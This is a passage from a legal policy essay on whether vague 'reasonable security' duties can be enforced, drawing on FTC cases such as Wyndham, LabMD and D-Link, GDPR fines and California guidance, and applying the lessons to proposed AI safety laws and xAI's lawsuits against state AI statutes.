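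Their evidence is mostly about how lawyers behave. Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at a large law firm, read every order as soon as it came out and used the cases to advise clients. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, recalled that staff cited earlier complaints and orders in internal memos when they proposed a new case. Levin also said the agency intended each order for "every similarly situated company" and sometimes sent warning letters to businesses that had not heeded the orders. Many states' consumer protection laws direct courts to consider the FTC's interpretations, so a federal settlement can influence state law too.

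Over the years, the complaints built up a fairly detailed list of bad practices. Solove and Hartzog found these, among others:

- storing or sending sensitive data without encryption, or with poor encryption
- leaving a website open to well-known attacks, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field
- using common passwords, letting people share them, or allowing unlimited login attempts
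- keeping data after the company no longer needs it
- failing to fix known weaknesses or to detect intruders
- failing to train employees
- giving data to contractors or customers without checking who they are or how they will protect it
- throwing records into unsecured dumpsters
- having no way for outside researchers to report a flaw (in a case against the phone maker HTC)

Solove and Hartzog note that the list closely matches the security rule for American health records, and that some of it came from the Safeguards Rule for financial companies. The FTC also relied heavily on what careful companies already did. David Vladeck, a former head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that the FTC compared a company's conduct with industry standards, and that the companies it sued could rarely make a serious argument that they had met those standards.

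The list supports Kennedy's observation that an open-ended standard turns into narrower rules as officials apply it. Most security engineers could use the list to find serious problems in an afternoon. Its status as law is more doubtful. The legal scholar Michael Scott complained that the FTC's unfairness cases were "seemingly filed at random", and two practicing lawyers, Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick, compared a company's position to Russian roulette.

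One objection is that a settlement binds only the company that signs it. If the FTC wins a contested case, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly does the same thing, but the statute expressly excludes consent orders from that power. A competitor that read the BJ's complaint and copied all five practices would have risked a new complaint but not a fine.

The settlements are also largely untested in court. Companies had good reasons to sign them whether or not the FTC was right. They usually paid nothing, admitted nothing and avoided the cost of a trial. They also expected judges to defer to the agency's reading of the law, a general practice that the Supreme Court ended for federal agencies in 2024. In 2021, the Court limited the FTC's ability to recover money by suing directly in federal court, which further reduced companies' financial risk from a first violation but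 may have given them more reason to contest the FTC's claims.

For a careful company, the most important objection is that complaints describe failures and seldom specify what would have been enough. The FTC faulted BJ's for five practices together, so a competitor that had encrypted its data but kept it for 30 days could not tell whether its security was reasonable. The orders are no clearer. HTC's order required safeguards "appropriate to respondent's size and complexity", which is another open-ended standard. Vladeck also said that FTC staff would not bring a close case. That protected companies from unfair surprises, but it also meant that the published cases were all far from the line companies were trying to find.

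Letters explaining why the FTC dropped an investigation are more useful for showing what counts as reasonable security. In 2015, for example, the FTC closed an inquiry into Morgan Stanley, where an employee had taken client data. It explained that the bank had sensible policies and had quickly fixed the faulty access control that the employee exploited. The FTC has published few letters like this.

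Critics disagree about the remedy. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, argued that case-by-case development had failed and that the FTC should issue formal guidelines. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time, though the article was mainly about unfair competition. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* urged nearly the opposite, that the FTC move closer to a true common law approach. Under true common law, plaintiffs sometimes lose, and those losses show which conduct is acceptable.

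### D-Link and the problem of near misses

D-Link, which sells routers and internet-connected cameras, was one of the few companies to fight the FTC. The FTC sued its American subsidiary in 2017, alleging that D-Link had built fixed login details into its products, failed to keep secret the digital key that proved its software updates were genuine, and ignored free software for protecting passwords. The FTC also alleged that attackers could have used simple tools to take over a device, and that the flaws had existed since 2011.

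On September 19, 2017, Judge James Donato, a federal trial judge in northern California, threw out half of the FTC's six claims, including the only one based on unfairness. In the *Order re Motion to Dismiss*, he wrote that the FTC had shown "a mere possibility of injury at best" and had not identified any consumer who had lost money or data, or even suffered an annoyance. He contrasted this with Wyndham, where the FTC had alleged more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

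Donato rejected D-Link's two broader arguments. D-Link said that Congress would have mentioned data security if it had wanted the FTC to regulate it, and that the agency had to publish clear requirements before it sued anyone. Donato wrote that Congress had left Section 5 open-ended on purpose, and that a 1947 Supreme Court decision allows agencies to develop the law through individual cases. He thought it would be impractical to make the FTC write rules before it could respond to new security problems.

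Three deception counts also survived, because D-Link had allegedly advertised security that its products lacked. The FTC could pursue them without showing that anyone had been hacked, but it had to identify a real promise. Donato did not accept that the word "SECURITY" on a brochure for a home surveillance camera was a promise that the camera was safe from hackers.

Donato allowed the FTC to try the unfairness claim again. According to Retail Consumer Products Law, a legal blog, he suggested that the agency might have had a stronger argument for injury if it had linked the claim to D-Link's advertising. The case later ended in a settlement with no finding of liability, as D-Link's lawyers at the Cause of Action Institute emphasized. The order is therefore one trial judge's view, which other courts do not have to follow.

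If other judges followed it, the FTC would struggle to use unfairness against near misses in AI. For example, a developer might accidentally leave a model's safeguards off for a weekend, when the model would have given detailed help with a nerve agent to anyone who asked, but nobody did. The FTC would have to show that the lapse was likely to cause substantial injury. Under the Hand formula, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster can justify a very expensive precaution, but few people would call that disaster likely. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness is more helpful because it counts a "significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial injury, but the test that Congress adopted in 1994 does not repeat those words.

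Deception would be the easier claim if the developer had told customers that the safeguards were always on. A written promise can therefore make a near miss enforceable even when a general duty does not. As in the early security cases, the disadvantage is that the developer can respond by promising less.

### California's list of controls

California law requires businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices" to protect personal information. In February 2016 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, published a report on the 657 breaches that organizations had reported to her office over the previous four years. The breaches affected more than 49 million records of California residents, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The report also explained what Harris considered "reasonable."

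She chose an existing technical standard, the Critical Security Controls, published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). The list then had 20 controls. The first was to keep an inventory of every device on the network, and the last was to hire people to attack the network as a test. ZwillGen's *Data Security Is a Legal Obligation* quotes the report's conclusion that failing to implement all the controls that apply to an organization "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

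With that sentence, Harris gave companies a more complete list than they could have assembled from a decade of FTC complaints. Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* called it a "striking effort to regulate-by-report". The firm also described it as a bright-line rule, which is only partly right because companies still had to decide which controls applied to them and how thoroughly to carry them out. For example, a small dental office would not keep the same kind of inventory as a bank.

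The list was also a minimum. The attorney general's opinion was that skipping any applicable control broke the law, but a company could not be sure it had complied even if it implemented all 20. Harris had not formally adopted the list as a regulation, so a judge could give the report some weight or ignore it.

Companies still had good reason to take it seriously, since it came from the official who could sue them. Their potential liability grew in 2020, when a new privacy law allowed Californians to claim $100 to $750 each after certain breaches caused by a lack of reasonable security. If a breach affected 100,000 people, the company might owe at least $10 million, even if no one proved a financial loss.

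### Europe's "appropriate" security

The European Union wrote its security duty into a statute. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires security "appropriate to the risk". Companies must consider the state of the art, the cost, the kind of data they handle and the risk to the people the data describes. The article lists encryption, recovery after an incident and regular testing as examples, to be used "as appropriate". Unlike the FTC, European regulators can fine a company for a first violation and do not have to prove that consumers were injured.

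Two of the first big cases came from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, which was then still applying the EU regulation. In 2018 an attacker entered British Airways' network with the login details of a supplier's employee, whose account did not require a second form of identification. The attacker then found an administrator's password in plain text and redirected card details that customers typed into the airline's website. British Airways did not notice for more than two months, until an outsider told it. The breach may have affected about 430,000 customers and staff.

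An intruder entered the Starwood hotel chain's reservation system in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 but did not find the intruder until 2018, after an estimated 339 million guest records had been exposed. The ICO criticized Marriott's weak monitoring and incomplete encryption. Most of these failures resembled those in the FTC's complaints, which suggests that "reasonable" and "appropriate" mean much the same thing when security is very poor.

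The fines were much harder to predict. In July 2019 the ICO said that it intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million and Marriott £99.2 million. In October 2020 it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million, reductions of 89 and 81 percent. The pandemic had badly hurt both businesses, but it explains only £4 million of each reduction. Most of the British Airways reduction came from a much lower starting point. In its final decision, the ICO started at £30 million, took off 20 percent for the airline's cooperation and other mitigating factors, and then subtracted £4 million for the pandemic. British Airways had objected to the ICO's use of an unpublished internal method that tied fines to a company's revenue, and the ICO did not rely on that method in the end.

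Both companies were found to have inadequate security. A regulator may be able to defend its judgment about what the duty required but still have trouble defending the size of a penalty. AI laws that cap penalties at a stated amount, as SB 53 does, avoid some disputes over size but weaken deterrence.

### Who has to prove that security was adequate?

In case C-340/21, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, the Bulgarian courts asked whether a data theft itself proved that an agency's security had been inadequate. Hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. One of those people sued for about €510, mainly over the fear that someone would misuse the data.

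The court held that a data breach does not by itself prove that an organization's security was inadequate. The GDPR requires appropriate security, which cannot stop every attack, so a judge must look at the actual measures and the actual risks. The court also held that the organization must prove its measures were appropriate, rather than the person suing having to prove they were poor. Fear that data will be misused can count as damage, the court added, if the person suing proves that the fear is real and well founded.

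| | Does anyone have to be harmed? | Who proves whether security was adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, deception | No | The FTC, by showing that a claim was misleading |
| FTC, unfairness | Yes, or injury must be likely | The FTC |
| GDPR, regulator's fine | No | The regulator must justify its finding, but the company must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| GDPR, suit for compensation | Yes, though well-founded fear can be enough | The company |

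Shifting the burden of proof makes a vague duty easier to enforce without making it clearer. It is most useful when the evidence is inside the company, as it usually is with AI. Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack and the developer kept no records of its safety tests. Without those records, the injured person would have trouble proving that the developer was careless. If the developer had to prove that it was careful, the lack of records would count against it. The rule gives companies a strong reason to document their work, though some will probably add paperwork without improving safety much.

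### What carries over to AI

Part of this experience applies directly to AI developers. The FTC can already act against an AI company that deceives its customers or protects their data badly. Model weights are computer files, so a developer that kept them unencrypted behind a default password would be repeating BJ's mistakes, as any competent security auditor would recognize. Laws that require reasonable security for weights can therefore build on two decades of complaints and technical standards.

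The people harmed also don't have to be the developer's customers. In one of its rare court victories, the FTC stopped a company called Accusearch from selling the confidential phone records of people who had bought nothing from it. Similarly, a person hurt by the misuse of a chatbot might count as an injured consumer without ever having used the chatbot.

The comparison with data security is much weaker for precautions specific to AI, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen or training it to refuse. Data security regulators could draw on a mature profession. When the FTC sued the clothing company Guess in 2003 over a website flaw, experts had been warning about that kind of flaw since at least 1997, and the fix was simple and public. There is no equally settled answer to how many weeks of testing a new model needs, or how often its safeguards may fail.

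Industry practice is also a poor guide when the industry consists of a few companies. Thousands of retailers handle credit cards, so a careless one stands out. If only six developers train the most advanced models and five of them skip a test, the FTC's usual method would make skipping it look reasonable. Courts can reject a common practice as unreasonable, as Judge Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry them. But Hand could see that radios were cheap and that they worked, which would often be harder for a judge to determine about a new AI safeguard.

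An AI regulator would also have fewer cases to choose from. Organizations reported more than three breaches a week to California alone, and most fell into a few familiar types. The FTC could pick the clearest examples, and it still averaged only about eleven privacy and security complaints a year. Known incidents involving frontier models are far fewer and have less in common. The FTC's early cases probably taught companies the most, so an AI regulator would not need to match its first 170, which would take 85 years at two cases a year. But at that rate, models would change a great deal between one case and the next.

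An AI regulator would therefore have to draw more guidance from each case, including near misses. Its published decisions would help most if they also explained what a company had done adequately, as the FTC did with Morgan Stanley. The FTC's unfairness power is a poor model for handling near misses because it requires actual or likely injury. Article 32 of the GDPR is a better model because it lets European regulators act on inadequate security before anyone has exploited it.

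## Can a company defeat a vague duty in court?

A company can challenge a vague safety duty at two points. When the government sues, it can argue that it could not have known what the law required. If it loses, it can argue that the resulting order is too vague to obey. In data security, the hotel company Wyndham failed with the first argument and the medical laboratory LabMD won with the second. AI developers can probably expect similar results, although they have better arguments against laws that regulate what they publish than against laws that regulate their precautions.

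### How clear does a law have to be?

The first argument rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which courts take to require fair notice. An ordinary person must be able to tell what a law prohibits before the government punishes them for breaking it. A law also fails if it is so vague that officials can enforce it against whomever they like.

Courts are strictest about vagueness in criminal laws. For example, the driver who got Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed limit struck down was appealing a conviction. Courts are much more lenient with civil laws that regulate business, and will strike one down for vagueness only if it amounts to "no rule or standard at all". This is partly because a fine is less serious than prison, and partly because businesses plan ahead and can be expected to look up the law before they act.

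A civil law can lose this lenient treatment if it restricts a constitutional right such as free speech, or if its penalties are heavy enough to resemble criminal punishment. AI developers could try both arguments, because California's SB 53 requires them to publish documents, which is a form of speech, and the House's FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of $1 million a day. But judges would probably consider a penalty's purpose as well as its size, and a large civil penalty is not automatically a criminal one.

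### Wyndham's three break-ins

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and connected their computers to its own network in Phoenix. According to the FTC, the company let hotels store card numbers as readable text. At one hotel, both the username and the password for remote access were "micros", the name of the software's developer. Another hotel's operating system had gone more than three years without a security update.

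Hackers first got into Wyndham's network through a Phoenix hotel in April 2008. They guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account, then sent data from more than 500,000 accounts to a website address in Russia. In March 2009 they took card details for about 50,000 customers from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed only two months later, after customers complained about fraudulent charges, and then found the same malware from the first attack. In late 2009 the hackers broke in again and took the details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels. In total, the FTC alleged, they obtained card information from more than 619,000 people and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud.

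The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012, and Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim. The trial judge refused. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), an opinion by Judge Thomas Ambro.

Wyndham first argued that the FTC had no power over data security. It said that a business does not treat customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself, and that the FTC could otherwise sue supermarkets for being sloppy about banana peels. Ambro replied that a supermarket with enough peels on the floor for 619,000 customers to fall should hardly be immune. Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have passed later laws giving the FTC specific powers over privacy if the agency already had a general one. Ambro found other reasons for those laws. For example, some required the FTC to write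 regulations that would otherwise have been optional.

Wyndham's argument about notice was more difficult. The company said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. That phrase comes from cases in which an agency interprets unclear wording and judges must accept any reasonable interpretation. Ambro explained that a company needs more warning in such cases because the agency could pick a more demanding reading than the best one, or change its reading after an election. When a judge looks for the best reading of a law, a good lawyer can often predict the result.

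But Wyndham had told the court seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved this kind of deference, because it did not want the judges to accept the agency's view that poor security could be unfair. If the judges owed the FTC no deference, they had to interpret the statute themselves. Wyndham was therefore entitled to notice of what the statute meant, but not of the FTC's interpretation.

Ambro had "little trouble" finding that Wyndham had received that much notice. Under the unfairness test, companies had to compare the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security. It was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had accused it of having no firewalls at critical points, rather than weak ones. Ambro thought the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack.

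The FTC's publications strengthened Ambro's conclusion. A 2007 guide for businesses had advised against many of the practices alleged in the Wyndham complaint. The FTC had also published its complaint against CardSystems, a payment company, and Ambro printed a table matching each allegation in it to one against Wyndham. This partly supports Solove and Hartzog's claim that FTC settlements work like common law. However, Ambro agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were of little use as guidance. He also noted that the FTC could not point to any time it had told the public to read its complaints.

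The Third Circuit did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable, and the case settled that December. A company that loses the argument about notice can still go to trial and try to show that it was careful.

SB 1047's duty to take "reasonable care" would very likely have passed Ambro's test. The engineers whose model gives weapons advice once in a thousand attempts don't know whether a court would call its release careless, but they can see that a court might. Ambro accepted that there would be borderline cases and held that due process does not entitle a company to a law precise enough to eliminate them.

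The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would be somewhat harder to defend than the unfairness test, which at least specifies what a company should weigh. "Acceptable" leaves open who must accept the risk and what they should compare it with. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would help, as would the minimum requirements it directs the Commerce Department to write.

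Companies have a much better argument when an agency changes its position after they act. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the programs aired. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it said that four weeks of testing was enough and then penalized a developer for stopping after four weeks.

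### What changed when courts stopped deferring to agencies

Ambro's reasoning depended on who has the final say about what a law means, and the Supreme Court changed that in June 2024. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

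*Loper Bright* helps companies challenge an agency's interpretation of the law. The FTC will need to persuade courts that its interpretations are the best ones, not merely reasonable, according to *Stay Inside the Lines*, an article on the decision's effects on the agency. The decision did not overturn the results of earlier cases, however, and *Wyndham* would have stood anyway because the Third Circuit had not deferred to the FTC.

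The decision probably weakens companies' notice defenses. Under Ambro's reasoning, a company could ask for "ascertainable certainty" because a court might defer to the agency. Without deference, every company can demand only notice of the statute's meaning, which is where Wyndham's own arguments left it. It will be harder for an agency to stretch a phrase like "reasonable care", but also harder for a company to argue that it had no notice of what the phrase meant.

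The first of two exceptions concerns choices that Congress deliberately leaves to an agency. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* explains that agencies never got their power to make these choices from *Chevron*, so they did not lose it when *Chevron* ended. *Loper Bright* itself mentions "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that can give an agency flexibility. Public Citizen's *How much deference must courts give federal consumer protection agency determinations* argues that Congress chose "unfair" to give the FTC the same flexibility. If a court agrees, it may decide what "unfair" means but still respect the FTC's judgment that certain conduct was unfair. The company could then reasonably ask for more warning that its conduct would be judged unfair.

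The other exception covers an agency's own regulations, where judges still sometimes defer to the agency's interpretation if the wording is truly ambiguous. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts might therefore apply the lenient test to a vague phrase written by Congress and the strict one to an equally vague phrase in the Commerce Department's minimum requirements.

*Loper Bright* matters less for SB 53 and the other state laws. State courts have their own practices for interpreting state law, and California's attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge in any case.

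### LabMD's unenforceable order

LabMD tested medical samples for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. The manager had set the program to share the whole "My Documents" folder with a network that typically had two to five million users. For most of a year, the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

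Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and then tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD, by then defunct, to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Outsiders would have to assess the program every two years for 20 years.

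LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair but threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order.

Tjoflat asked what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. Suppose the agency tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks some safeguard, x, and asks the judge to punish the company for disobeying the order by holding it in contempt. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order doesn't mention x or help the judge choose between the experts. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than showing that a violation probably happened, so the FTC must lose.

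If the judge sided with the FTC and told LabMD to add x, the judge would be changing the order at a hearing meant to determine whether LabMD had broken it. The FTC could come back later to ask for y, and then z. Tjoflat thought the judge would end up managing LabMD's business on the agency's behalf. The FTC can also enforce its orders by suing for civil penalties, but he held that this requires an equally specific order.

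Courts have good reason to demand more precision from an order than from a statute. Legislators write for thousands of companies whose circumstances they cannot foresee, while whoever writes an order knows which company it covers and what went wrong there. Tjoflat even suggested an order that would have worked, one requiring the company to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

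His reasoning is open to criticism because judges and juries in negligence cases often choose between experts who disagree about reasonable care, although they don't need clear and convincing evidence to do so. The order also had more content than his example implies. It required LabMD to put specific employees in charge, assess risks in areas such as training and network design, and test its safeguards, but it did not specify which safeguards LabMD needed.

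Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow *LabMD*. But the FTC Act lets a company challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so most national companies could choose the Eleventh Circuit.

A similar order against an AI developer would have the same defect. Suppose a state proves that a company released a model carelessly, and the judge orders the company to "take reasonable care to prevent misuse". The state later complains that the company's filter is too weak, and each side brings an expert. The judge could avoid this dispute by barring the company from offering the model until outside testers have spent 20 business days trying to get nerve agent instructions from it and failed in at least 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. That order would be easy to enforce, but someone would have to justify the numbers. The FRONTIER Act's corrective orders would probably need the same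 kind of detail, though an order simply to stop offering a model would not.

### What FTC orders have contained since

The FTC began writing more detailed orders in 2019. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, cited *LabMD* as one reason. He pointed to seven orders from the previous year that named specific safeguards, such as annual staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates. The orders also required a senior manager to certify compliance every year and gave the FTC more control over the outside assessors.

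The router maker D-Link agreed to one of the seven. It had to test its products for weaknesses before release, update their software automatically and accept reports of flaws from outside researchers. In 2023 the FTC required Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, to use multi-factor authentication for employees with access to customers' data.

These orders largely solve the problem Tjoflat identified for the safeguards they name. If Drizly let an employee into a customer database with only a password, a judge could see the violation without an expert. But the orders also keep a general duty to maintain a comprehensive security program. A company that adopted every named safeguard but neglected something else could still rely on *LabMD*. Because the companies agreed to these orders instead of appealing, judges have had little chance to decide whether the added detail is enough.

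The older, vaguer wording still gave the FTC some leverage. In 2015 LifeLock, an identity-theft protection company, paid $100 million to settle contempt charges, including one that it had failed to maintain the comprehensive security program an earlier order required. Since *LabMD*, a company facing that charge has had a stronger reason to fight it.

### M.D. Anderson's lost laptops and thumb drives

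A company can also defeat a safety duty by showing that it did what the text literally required. M.D. Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, did this after losing three unencrypted devices that held patient data. In 2012, a thief stole a laptop with data on 29,021 patients, and a trainee lost a thumb drive with data on more than 2,000. In 2013, a visiting researcher lost another thumb drive with data on nearly 3,600.

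The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital $4,348,000. After the hospital went to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, HHS admitted that it could not defend more than $450,000. Judge Andrew Oldham's opinion in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021) struck down the whole penalty and sent the case back to the agency.

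The HHS regulation required hospitals to "implement a mechanism to encrypt" patient data, unless they had good reason to protect it another way. M.D. Anderson had a written encryption policy, gave employees a device for encrypting data and trained them to use it. HHS argued that the hospital should have done more, since the three devices were not encrypted. Oldham rejected this argument because the regulation did not specify how well the mechanism had to work.

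An AI law that required developers to "implement a mechanism to detect misuse" would have the same gap, because a filter that missed most dangerous requests would still be a mechanism. Lawmakers could require an "effective" mechanism instead, but then they would have to either define the result they wanted or accept an open-ended standard again.

SB 53 avoids part of the problem by requiring developers to implement and "comply with" their frameworks. Under M.D. Anderson's own policy, confidential data on portable devices "must be encrypted". If the law had required the hospital to comply with that policy, each unencrypted device could have been a violation.

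A second HHS regulation prohibited disclosing patient data. Oldham held that losing a device is not disclosure, because the hospital had not acted to reveal anything and HHS could not show that anyone outside the hospital had received the data. Similarly, a law against "releasing" model weights without safeguards might not cover a developer that left them where a thief could copy them. Lawmakers who want to cover theft should explicitly require security.

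Oldham also objected that HHS had treated similar hospitals differently. A burglar had stolen a Cedars-Sinai employee's unencrypted laptop, which held data on more than 33,000 patients, and HHS had imposed no penalty. The agency said it judged each case on its own facts. Oldham agreed that it should, but said it still had to explain the difference, because otherwise it could "give free passes to its friends and hammer its enemies". Finally, HHS had used an annual limit of $1.5 million for a type of violation that Congress had capped at $100,000.

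The requirement to treat like cases alike could constrain an AI regulator. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each can easily compare its treatment with its competitors'. If the commerce secretary suspended one model under the FRONTIER Act and left a similar one on the market, the secretary would probably have to explain why. Publishing reasons for dropping investigations, as the FTC did with Morgan Stanley, would make this easier. State attorneys general have more freedom because they can choose which cases to bring and generally ask a court for penalties instead of imposing them.

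### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. The suits show how developers might challenge a law like SB 53, although none of them concerns catastrophic risk.

The California suit, filed in December 2025, produced the most useful ruling. It challenges AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering at least 12 topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

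xAI said that it could not tell what "high-level summary" or "dataset" meant, or what it had to disclose beyond the 12 topics. Bernal thought "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear by itself but that the list made up for this. He pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. A list can be incomplete without being too vague, he added, since a law with no list at all can be clear enough. xAI also asked whether the law covered systems that a developer had licensed from someone else, but it had not said that it had any. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

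Developers who challenge a safety law before anyone enforces it will often have difficulty, because a judge may want to see a hard case they actually face rather than a hypothetical one.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal reasoned that the summaries help customers choose between products, and so treated them as commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than political speech. California still had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than necessary. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point but did not think it likely on the evidence so far.

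SB 53's frameworks might be harder to defend as commercial speech because their main purpose is to prevent disasters, not to help customers. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that in November 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states let California's climate disclosure laws require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The ruling suggests that requiring a developer to give its opinion about the chance of a catastrophe, which is closer to a report on financial risk, may be harder to defend than requiring it to state that it ran a certain test, which resembles the reports the court allowed.

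Laws that ban particular content are more vulnerable to free speech claims. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material on free speech grounds. In July 2026, xAI made a similar claim against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos. The Minnesota law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation.

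xAI lost the first round in Minnesota mainly because it was late. It sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect. The judge denied that request and then, on September 4, a longer-lasting injunction, without discussing whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

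Colorado's law came closest to a general duty of care. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). xAI sued in April 2026 on free speech, vagueness and other constitutional grounds. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* lists some of the terms the company called poorly defined, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination". These terms concern which systems and harms the law covered, not how careful a developer had to be. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated equal protection.

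xAI stopped enforcement within three weeks without winning any argument in court. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The agreement also protects xAI from later enforcement over anything it does before then. xAI does not have to file the injunction request until 28 days after the state finishes its regulations, and xAI had not filed it by mid-November, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

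By July, Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Its replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new regulations for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the replacement, but the court may never rule on whether the original duty of "reasonable care" was too vague.

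## What do detailed technical rules gain, and how fast do they go out of date?

A company that stores customer records unencrypted can argue for years about whether its security was "reasonable". It has much less to argue about if a rule requires encryption. Detailed rules work well where good practice is settled and changes slowly, as it does for passwords and stored files, but badly where lawmakers would have to choose a test score or safeguard that may be outdated a year later.

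The FTC has applied both an open-ended standard and detailed rules to the same companies. Its Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that lease vehicles. The version that took effect in 2003 was mostly an open-ended standard. It required a written security program "appropriate" to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, but let the company choose its safeguards.

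The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) added a list. Among other things, a company must now:

- encrypt customer data in storage and when sending it over outside networks
- use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone
- give employees access only to the data they need, and log what they do with it
- delete most data within two years of last using it to serve the customer
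- stage a simulated attack every year and scan for known weaknesses every six months, unless it monitors its systems continuously
- put one qualified person in charge, who must report to the board at least once a year

Most of these items still leave companies a lot of choice. The FTC considered only encryption and multi-factor authentication fairly prescriptive, and a company can use a substitute for either if the person in charge of its security approves it. An investigator can therefore ask for the safeguard or the approval. A company with neither has clearly broken the rule, though one that has the approval may still need to defend it.

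### Why the FTC added the list

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter cited Equifax, a credit bureau that suffered a huge breach in 2017. According to the FTC, Equifax missed a serious flaw for four months because its scanner did not cover its whole network, and it left data on 145 million people unencrypted. But the FTC had accused Equifax of violating the old, open-ended version of the rule, and the company agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. Since the old rule was enough to punish Equifax, the new list was worth adding only if clearer instructions would make other companies act before a breach.

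The FTC's better argument was about supervision. Some commenters objected that federal guidelines did not require most banks to encrypt stored data. The FTC replied that examiners regularly visit banks and judge their security, but it could not examine every lender and car dealer, so those companies had to be able to tell what to do from the text alone. Schuett and colleagues reason similarly about AI, recommending principles only with close supervision. The state attorneys general who enforce AI laws have no examiners inside developers' offices, which is a reason for those laws to include more rules.

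FTC commissioners adopted the amendments three to two. The dissenters, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, called the changes "wholly unsupported by record evidence", according to the National Law Review. JD Supra reported that they also objected to the burden on small firms and doubted that one approach would suit every company. Khan and Slaughter answered that a company with a simple system could use simple procedures.

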